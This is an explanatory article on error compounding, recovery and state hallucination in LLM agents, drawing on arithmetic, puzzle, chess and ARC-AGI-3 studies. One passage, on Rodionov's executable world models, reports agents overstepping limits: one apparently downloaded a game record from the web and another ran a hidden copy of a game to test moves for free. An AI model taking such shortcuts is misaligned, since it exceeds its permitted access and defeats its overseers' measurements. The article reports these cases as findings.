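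Agents on more realistic tasks recover from some errors, though not most. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a second model to judge Qwen3-8B's runs on two tests of tool use, and found that the agent eventually repaired 18.74% of its erroneous steps. This is the share of errors ever repaired, while the $r = 0.2$ in the example is the chance of recovery at every step, which would let an agent repair almost all its errors in a long run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that 69.5% of runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task.

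Error messages make a large difference. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, most agents eventually got past errors that the game reported, often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse when a task required preparation over several stages and the game gave no message when they missed something.

The return rate also seems to fall as an error gets older. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained agents that operate desktop software to recover from mistakes. After training, they could repair some errors that were up to 15 steps old, but none that were 20 or more steps old. Repair got worse once the screenshots showing the cause had left the agent's working memory. If $r$ shrinks with an error's age, an agent that does not recover early may never return, and $r/(e+r)$ is too high.

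*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that led to failure entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it, and none of the responses removed the error. Because the study excludes runs in which an agent noticed its error and went on to succeed, these figures don't measure how often agents recover.

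### Why the error rate rises during a task

The remaining assumption is that $p$ stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, adds its value to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

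Each turn was scored on whether the model correctly updated the total it gave on the previous turn, even if that total was wrong. A model that is off by 10 and then adds the next value correctly gets credit for the turn. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means the model is making new errors, not just carrying an old one forward.

The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and had 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half its runs. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

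When Sinha and colleagues tested models separately on looking up a word and adding two numbers, the models remained almost perfect over many turns. They did somewhat worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and much worse when they also had to look up the numbers.

Turn accuracy also fell as the task went on. Two possible causes were the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, so a history full of wrong totals may make another wrong total more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

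To separate the effect of a long history from self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The length of the history stayed about the same, so any difference between these conditions had to come from the errors. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, which points to an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, so self-conditioning also had an effect.

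Larger models handled long histories better. When the history was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. Overall, larger models had a longer horizon because they made fewer errors to begin with.

Letting the model think before each answer reduced self-conditioning much more. Qwen3 models trained to reason privately kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the task right, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. Another reason they suggest is that the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers.

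Gemma3 models without the special training still self-conditioned when asked to reason step by step. Asking models to check their previous totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped because the running-sum task requires only the latest total from the past. But in the list game, this would hide removals that the agent needs to know about.

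Self-conditioning may also affect agents in richer environments. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published records of failed runs and estimated that the failures resembled self-conditioning in 48% of cases in ALFWorld (a text game about household chores), 33% in a shopping simulation, and 20% in a test of general assistants. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and an agent may repeat a bad plan because it has no better one, rather than because its earlier errors influenced it.

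*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) supplies better evidence from six small models that call software tools. After a failed call, the models were more likely to repeat it exactly. Most of this effect came from having the failed call in the text, not from the error message. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also altered the earlier text, this time in long factual answers, and found that length and earlier errors had separate effects.

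These effects vary by skill. Serval's ledger task also required Qwen3-8B to recognize records it had already seen. Its recognition errors rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, but it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Adding one to the previous number is much easier than a lookup plus a two-digit addition, which probably explains why the count stayed accurate when the running sum did not. But when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs.

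Thinking doesn't guarantee a constant error rate $p$ either, even for the same step in the same kind of task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations to carry out in a single answer, with private reasoning switched on. Each 48-step chain had a 24-step version that was exactly its first half. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when that was the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. A follow-up traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger drop when Zhao doubled its task from 48 steps to 96.

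### How far models could get in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could look up and add in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Thinking models did far better. The last column below shows the constant step accuracy that would produce each result, calculated from the compounding formula.

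| Model (September 2025) | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 got five times as far as Claude 4 Sonnet on the running-sum task, although its implied accuracy per step was only about 0.04 percentage points higher. These figures describe net accuracy, since a model that reasons before it answers may correct some of its own errors. They are also more than a year old, and all four models are well behind the leaders in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results. The running-sum task is also a narrow test, because an agent in a long game needs this kind of reliability but also has to choose its own moves.

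### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

An argument about puzzles partly motivated this work. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, reported that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once a puzzle gets complex enough. Its best-known example was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The models had to write out every move, and any illegal move counted as failure.

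Models including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled small stacks but began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, despite having plenty left. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in carrying out exact logical steps.

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of the solution, so a smooth exponential decline in success rate can look like a sudden collapse. In one test, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which need at least 255 moves. If its accuracy per move was constant, that accuracy was $p = 0.182^{1/255}$, or about 99.3%. Nine disks need at least 511 moves, and the same accuracy would give a success rate of about 3%, which is less than one expected success in 25 attempts.

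Errors compounding at a constant rate don't explain every result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If $p$ were constant, the number of disks wouldn't affect the chance of getting through the first 50 moves. Zhao later found the same kind of pattern in chains of arithmetic, where early steps became less reliable when they were part of a longer task.

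The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely with Claude Opus. One of its two main objections to the experiments was that long solutions exceed the output limit. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. But Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, and suggested that they ended their answers early rather than running out of tokens. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

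An output limit would explain missing moves better than wrong ones. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that in Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, far from any limit. They also set the temperature to zero for DeepSeek-R1, which removes the random choice of tokens, and the model still failed at eight disks.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether output limits explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. Output limits may have affected the tallest stacks, but they can't explain the failures at eight disks.

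Lawsen was right in his other objection, that Shojaee and colleagues had counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases, while noting that models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

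When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles, because some moves are much easier to get right than others.

Sinha and colleagues interpret the Hanoi failures as execution errors, in which the models know the plan and follow it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. Supplying the algorithm didn't help, which fits this interpretation well, because it should have helped if the models had lacked a plan. Lawsen also found, in a small number of trials, that several models could write a correct program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. An agent that can run such a program doesn't have to execute the moves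 itself, though this is less useful in a game whose rules it doesn't yet know. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes failures in long puzzles mostly to execution, and finds that dividing a task into isolated steps improves reliability more than just shortening the context.

Some failures don't look like slips. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Tower of Hanoi. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves, but they went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the goal. They could undo every one of those moves, so in the terms of the repair model they always had a way back. A lower rate of slips would not have led them to choose the better moves they needed.

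### Do agents have a half-life?

The compounding formula can also describe tasks with no obvious steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that success rates on METR's 170 research and software tasks fell roughly as they would if an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. The success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

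$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is $p^t$ in continuous time, and $T_{50}$ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

The formula predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 32%, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit to suggest that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

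People's success rate fell more slowly than this curve as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant risk of failure would have reduced their success rate to 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) Perhaps people are better at fixing earlier mistakes, or perhaps the graph mixes people of different ability.

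By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had changed position. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k}$$

Here $c$ sets the overall time scale. When $k = 1$ the risk of failure is constant, and when $k$ is below 1 it declines as the task goes on. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

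The choice between a constant risk and a Weibull curve matters most when the required success rate is high. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a constant risk implies that it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 52 seconds. A Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ lowers that limit to about three seconds, but raises the predicted success rate on two-hour tasks from 25% to 35%. Ord also notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so the actual 99% horizon is unknown.

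A declining curve doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to make an error as it works. Suppose half of all games are hard, with a 10% risk of error at each step, and half are easy, with a 0.1% risk. The average risk on the first step is about 5%. After 50 steps, the agent has failed in nearly all the hard games, so the average risk in the remaining games is about 0.15%, even though the risk never changed within any single game. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao has since proved that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can't rule out a constant or even rising risk within each task.

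METR ran many of its tasks several times. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of the same task will tend to have the same outcome. Zhao used how often outcomes matched to correct for the mix of difficulties and found no evidence that the risk of failure declines. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested that the risk rises, but results from the newer data were less consistent.

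Even this correction assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao's arithmetic experiment shows that this assumption can fail, and final outcomes alone usually don't show whether it has. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, on tasks that share the same opening steps. METR's tasks would need new scoring for this, but the program that runs a game already tracks the true state after every move.

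## Hallucination about the state of the game

Because a game program tracks the true state, researchers can check an agent's beliefs about the game against it. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case of mistaken beliefs, in which agents sometimes searched for bombs that their team had already defused and announced details of bombs they had not inspected.

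In their game, three agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie move between five rooms that contain five bombs. Each bomb has a sequence of one to three colors, and the team defuses it by applying wire cutters of those colors in the right order. Every agent carries cutters in two of the three colors. On its turn, an agent can move to an adjacent room, inspect a bomb to learn its sequence, or apply a cutter, and it can also message its teammates. It sees the contents of its own room, the team's score and its teammates' locations, but it learns what its teammates have done only if they tell it.

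### What counts as a hallucination

A state hallucination is a statement or move that presupposes something false about the game, which the evidence given to the agent contradicts or doesn't support. Identifying one requires checking the true state to see whether the belief is false, and the agent's prompt to see whether the agent had good reason to hold it.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination without considering whether the model had good reason for its claim. The paper specifies a reference world, made up of possible states, histories and rules, and labels each claim in a model's output as true, false or unknown in that world. A single false claim makes the output a hallucination, even if the model had no way to look up the answer. This works well for factual questions, such as who won a Nobel Prize. In a card game, however,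 a player who sensibly inferred that an opponent held the ace, but was wrong, would also count as hallucinating. The paper does distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", so an agent that presents a guess as a guess isn't hallucinating under this definition.

Agents also express beliefs by acting. An agent that applies a red cutter to a bomb is assuming that red comes next, even if it doesn't write this. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of agent hallucination, therefore tests for actions that are unfaithful to the task instructions, the history or the current observation.

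The moves in this table are made up, but they follow the rules of the bomb game.

| Move | What the agent had to go on | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha goes to Room 6 to look for a bomb, and there is none. | Nobody has visited Room 6. | Ignorance |
| Bravo inspects bomb 2 for the second time. | Bravo inspected it in round 3, but the harness has since dropped that round. | Forgetting |
| Charlie announces that bomb 4 is blue, then red. It is red, then blue. | Nobody has inspected bomb 4. | State hallucination |
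| Alpha tries to go straight from Room 5 to Room 8. | The prompt lists every hallway, and none connects these rooms. | State hallucination |
| Bravo and Charlie both walk to a bomb that needs only one of them. | Both know the bomb's sequence and each other's plans. | Planning error |
| Bravo writes "green should do it" and names no action in the required format. | Bravo knows that the bomb needs green. | Formatting error |
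| Charlie goes back to cut bomb 1, which Alpha has defused. | Charlie last saw the bomb live. Since then the score has risen by 10 while Alpha was in that room. | Borderline |

In the borderline case, Charlie's belief that the bomb was live was true when Charlie formed it, and no message has corrected it. Going back to check would be reasonable. But the score and Alpha's location suggest that the bomb is gone, so an agent certain that it was still live would be ignoring evidence. We can't tell from the move alone how certain Charlie was.

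It is also debatable whether Alpha's attempt to reach Room 8 was a hallucination. Li and colleagues attribute moves like this to the model overlooking instructions far back in the prompt, and they use "hallucination" only for false beliefs about things like bombs. Alpha may well have made the move because it overlooked the map, but it still acted as if there were a hallway where none exists.

Forgetting often leads to hallucination, though it doesn't have to. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested two small models on short games in which a late step depended on an earlier fact, with ten possible answers. In 400 games per model, the harness had dropped the fact by the time the model needed it, and the model couldn't look it up again. GPT-6 Luna picked an answer in 387 of these games and was right in 31, which is close to chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 never picked one. The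 387 answers are an upper limit on GPT-6 Luna's hallucinations, because a model can choose an option without believing it is right.

The scoring in this experiment favored guessing, because a guess had a one-in-ten chance of success while declining to answer always scored zero. A benchmark that reports only success rates would therefore rank the guessing model slightly higher.

### False beliefs about the position, the rules and the last move

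An agent can be wrong about the current state of the game even when the prompt describes it in full. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models on grids of at most ten by ten squares, with the contents of each square given as a word, and asked for the player's coordinates. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, failed completely. Models with up to 8 billion parameters did better but still often gave the wrong square. Since the prompt contained the whole grid and the task required no memory of earlier turns, these models had misread the text.

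A false belief about the rules can do more damage. In LS20, one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player has limited energy and can refuel at each station only once. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that assumed the stations were reusable, went back to a spent one and ran out of energy.

An agent can also be wrong about its own last move. In the list game, the agent removed the 4 but believed it had removed the 9. In the bomb game, Alpha might tell the team it is moving to Room 8 before learning that the move failed. Its teammates may then form false beliefs about what Alpha knows.

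Some of these errors last longer than others. If the agent misread the board or misjudged its last move, reading the board accurately can correct the mistake, but it won't correct a mistake about the rules. In the belief update described earlier, a mistake about a rule corresponds to a wrong transition function $T$, so the agent will predict the wrong next state whenever that rule applies, even if it does the rest of the update correctly.

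### How false beliefs arise

An LLM agent normally keeps no separate record of the position and has to work it out from the history on each turn. A gap or slip in that work leaves no visible trace unless the model writes the position down. Li and colleagues consider this lack of an explicit record the main reason for hallucination in the bomb game. (A model may also encode more about the position than it reports, a possibility covered later under bad choices.)

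A language model can produce a plausible continuation even when it lacks evidence. In a game where other bombs have color sequences, "Bomb 4 is blue, then red" is a likely sentence. GPT-6 Luna's guesses fit this explanation, but Claude Haiku 5.5 refused to choose, which shows that a model can also learn to stop when it doesn't know.

A model can also form false beliefs about a game because it looks familiar. If the screen resembles Tetris, the model may draw on the large amount it has read about Tetris to predict what happens next, even though little of it may apply. The evidence for this comes from chess and ARC-AGI-3.

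Old observations can also mislead an agent. Its history contains statements such as "there is a bomb in this room", which stay in the text even after they stop being true. The agent has to work out which ones later events have made false. This is harder when other players can change the world out of its sight, as in the bomb game.

### The bomb-defusal study and written belief states

Li and colleagues tested teams of ChatGPT and GPT-4 agents, using model versions from March 2023. The agents kept the rules and the previous two rounds in their prompts, up to 4,096 tokens. In one condition, each GPT-4 agent also kept a written belief state:

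1. The agent receives its observation.
2. It updates a short text that lists what it believes about the rooms and bombs. After inspecting bomb 1, for example, it changes the bomb's sequence from "unknown" to "red".
3. It chooses an action and a message, using the updated text.
4. The text stays in the history, so the fact survives after the original observation has dropped out.

Defusing a bomb earned the team 10 points for each color in its sequence. The maximum score was 90, and the team had at most 30 rounds. Each condition had three trials with randomized layouts and sequences. The temperature was zero, so random token sampling is unlikely to explain the errors.

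| Team | Score | Rounds | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 38 | 30.0 | – |
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with written beliefs | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Planner | 90 | 6.0 | – |

The written beliefs cut the time by more than half and brought GPT-4 close to a system trained on this game for 45 million steps. This reduction is large compared with the variation between trials (standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 rounds), but three trials is a very small sample.

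The planner is an oracle that was given every bomb's location and sequence and controlled all three players centrally. The agents first had to find the bombs and inspect them. Five inspections alone take the whole team nearly two rounds, so part of the gap between the agents' 12.3 rounds and the planner's 6.0 was unavoidable. Six rounds may not be the minimum, because the planner guarantees only an optimal score.

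The share of valid actions is a poor measure of hallucination. It counts outputs that the game could parse as legal actions, so a formatting error lowers it, but going to look for a bomb that has already been defused may not. Fewer invalid actions also explain only part of the improvement. Removing every invalid action from GPT-4's games, with nothing else changed, would still have left them at about 20 rounds ($28.3 \times 0.718$). At least half of the 16 rounds saved must therefore have come from using valid moves better.

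Li and colleagues measured this more directly by asking the agents during play about their own knowledge. Human annotators compared the answers with the full record. GPT-4 was right 80.0% of the time without written beliefs and 97.2% with them. This is good evidence that the agents' beliefs became more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the model had been inventing facts or losing track of real ones. Because the prompt included only two rounds of history, the belief text also served as memory. It repeated important facts near the end of the prompt, where the model was less likely to overlook them.

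The accuracy of a written belief state depends on the model that writes it. The small Qwen3 models that couldn't locate the player would have recorded wrong coordinates and treated them as evidence in later turns. Stronger models sometimes keep such records without being asked. In ARC Prize's replays, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which give the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction.

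### Illegal moves

Hallucination is difficult to measure across a whole game because false beliefs can appear at any step and may never become visible. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), benchmarks often cover only one type of hallucination, and few studies follow how hallucinations build up over many steps. Liu and colleagues propose using games and other synthetic worlds, where a program can label every claim, and have built a benchmark, HalluWorld, that works this way.

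Illegal moves are much easier to count. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that they become more common as games get more complicated, from tic-tac-toe to Connect Four to chess. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Kaggle chess competition came from illegal moves.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested whether illegal moves depend on how familiar a position is. It used 500 positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions had appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Nearly familiar positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not appear in the database. Unfamiliar positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered across the board. The model received the complete position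 in standard notation and had to suggest one move.

| Model, with the least reasoning available | Familiar | Nearly familiar | Unfamiliar | Unreadable answers, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 14.4% |

The first three columns of figures give the share of moves counted as illegal. Forgetting can't explain why this share rose when the pieces stood in unusual places, since the prompt contained the whole position. The rules of chess were also the same in every position, so an agent that applied them to an accurate picture of the board would have no reason to break them more often in the unusual ones. The results suggest that these models relied partly on familiar patterns to judge which moves were legal.

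The last column matters because Pleiss and colleagues also counted an answer as illegal if a program couldn't read it as a chess move. Claude Opus 4.6's illegal-move rate averaged about 30% across the three kinds of position, and nearly half of those illegal moves were unreadable answers. Almost all of Gemini 3 Flash's illegal moves were readable, so they are better evidence of hallucination.

GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves when it reasoned more. With minimal reasoning, it made illegal moves in at least 70% of the unfamiliar positions. The researchers don't state the exact rate with moderate reasoning, but it can't have been above 30%. They scored each move by how much it worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, and gave illegal moves the maximum penalty of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average in unfamiliar positions was 299. If more than 30% of its moves had been illegal,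 those moves alone would have pushed the average above 300. At this setting, it used about 17,000 tokens per unfamiliar position, compared with 3,400 per familiar one.

*ChessArena* (2025) reports unreadable and illegal moves separately. In one mode, OpenAI's o3 gave an unreadable answer 51.1% of the time and an illegal move only 1.6% of the time. Combining the two into a single failure rate would make o3 look badly confused about the board, when its main problem was formatting.

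On the same benchmark, listing the legal moves in the prompt reduced illegal moves from 8.7% to 0.3% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking and from 30.7% to 0.2% for Qwen3-8B-Chess. But a model can copy a move from the list while still being wrong about where the pieces are, so these figures are weak evidence of how many false beliefs remained.

### Checking moves with a program

For an unfamiliar game, somebody has to write the code that decides which moves are legal. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash do this itself:

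1. The model writes two functions, one that proposes moves and one that judges whether a move is legal.
2. The program tries them out in the game, for up to 1,000 steps in each of ten copies.
3. When a move fails, the model receives the error and revises the code. A search procedure keeps several versions and chooses which one to revise next.
4. Training stops when every move is legal or time runs out.

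During real play, the model suggests a move and the code checks it. If the code rejects the move, the model gets a warning and tries again.

This was tested on 145 games from TextArena, a public collection of text games, after hints about available moves were removed from some of them. The resulting code made no illegal moves in new test runs of all 145 games. Playing strength was then measured on 16 two-player games and 16 one-player games. In the two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. In the one-player games, Flash's average reward was 0.745 with the checker and 0.673 without it, compared with 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

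In the one-player result, removing every illegal move raised the reward by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left Gemini 2.5 Flash about a quarter of the scale below the maximum. A legality check wouldn't have stopped the agent in the list game from removing the 4 instead of the 9, because that move was legal. The method also requires a lot of practice in the game before the real match begins, which an agent can't get if it is playing the game for the first time and every action counts against it.

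### False rules in ARC-AGI-3

The main thing an agent has to discover in ARC-AGI-3 is the rules. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of public-set games. They wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three types of failure.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By step 4, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the container, and by step 6 it had seen another action apply the paint, but it never combined them into a plan. The model's beliefs in this example were true but incomplete, so the failure is closer to ignorance of the goal than to hallucination, although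 ARC Prize calls it a "false world model".

Models also mistook the game for a familiar one, which is a clearer case of false belief. GPT-5.5 treated LS20, a game about matching keys, as the arcade game Breakout. In other replays, the models mistook the game for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and spent their actions testing those games' rules.

The models could also win a level while misunderstanding its rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported the active character. Winning seemed to confirm this belief. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model turned its mistake into a new rule, that clicking a target would fill it, and never recovered.

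Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when it was false, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but often failed to commit to it. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the central mirror effect but went on considering Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi as explanations.

The analysis doesn't give the number of replays in each group, so we can't tell how much of the gap each type of failure caused. GPT-5.5's normal runs didn't include its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to use a separate run in which it asked the model to describe its thinking. Both models also played without access to their earlier reasoning, which may explain some of the cases in which they seemed to keep a theory too long or drift between theories. This is quite likely, because OpenAI got large gains from retaining a later model's reasoning.

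GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored under 0.5% on the semi-private games. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the best models have since come close to 100%. The replays are useful examples of how models adopt false rules, but they don't show how the current leading models play.

### Writing the rules as a program

An agent can make its beliefs about the rules testable by writing them as code, because a program makes definite predictions that the harness can compare with what happens in the game. For example, a program has to predict what happens on a second visit to a station, which the sentence "the stations restore energy" leaves unclear.

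*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) presents an early system of this kind. The agent writes a Python model of the game, checks that it reproduces everything seen so far, and simplifies the code as it learns more. It then uses the model to plan. As the agent carries out a plan, a separate program compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first difference. The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, and solved 8 and scored 41.29% with GPT-5.4. It played each game once, and Rodionov did not restart interrupted runs. Runs usually take longer when an agent struggles, which makes them more likely to be interrupted, so restarting them would have tended to discard low scores.

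Rodionov also found that agents with access to a computer can learn about a game in unintended ways. In an earlier version, one agent appears to have downloaded a record of the game from the web, and another started a second copy of a game, where it could try moves without using actions. Rodionov blocked these methods and discarded the old results.

Schema, the system behind the 99% public score mentioned earlier, follows a similar cycle. The agent writes a program $P$ that takes the program's own stored information $z_t$, the current observation $o_t$ and an action $a_t$, and predicts the next observation:

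$$(\hat{o}_{t+1},\ z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)$$

The stored information matters because the screen may not show everything, such as whether a station is spent. The harness then supports four steps:

1. The agent writes or revises $P$.
2. The harness replays the entire history through $P$ and lists every action for which the prediction $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ differs from what the agent saw.
3. The agent searches for a plan inside $P$, which costs no actions in the real game. It can look for a way to win or for an experiment that would settle a doubt.
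4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and cancels the rest as soon as a prediction fails.

Zeng and colleagues first announced a score of 99%, which combined results from two models and included reruns of the low-scoring games. Their later paper scores each model separately on the 25 public games. The baseline is the same model in an ordinary coding harness, which already lets it keep notes and run code.

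| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high reasoning | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game.

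| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No check during a plan | 52.4% |

The largest drop came from removing the check during a plan, because a false rule did much more harm when nothing forced the agent to notice it was false. The agent that ran out of energy in LS20 was playing without this check, and it took 42 more actions after its program's first failed prediction. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions taken without the check came after a failed prediction within the same plan.

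The check against the history catches a different mistake, in which the agent corrects one belief but makes others wrong. In ar25, an agent without this check changed its program to fit the current level better, and the share of past observations that the program could reproduce fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

Schema's advantage comes partly from better planning, not only from better beliefs. At one point in LS20, the version without planning tools had a program that passed all 252 of its checks, so its picture of the game was accurate as far as the evidence showed. The agent still took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the complete system, because it worked out its routes by hand.

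Keeping rules in code also helps in long games. In MazeBench, a large puzzle world, Schema's program had about 2,000 lines after 20,000 actions, while a version that kept its rules in prose had over 6,000 lines of notes. Schema learned early how the player slides on ice. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-step route through a new room, and every prediction along the way was correct.

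A program can pass every check and still be wrong. After one visit to a refueling station, for example, the history fits both a program in which stations are reusable and one in which each station works only once. Replaying old observations can't show which is right. The agent has to return to the station or find some other clue, which is why the check during play is so valuable.

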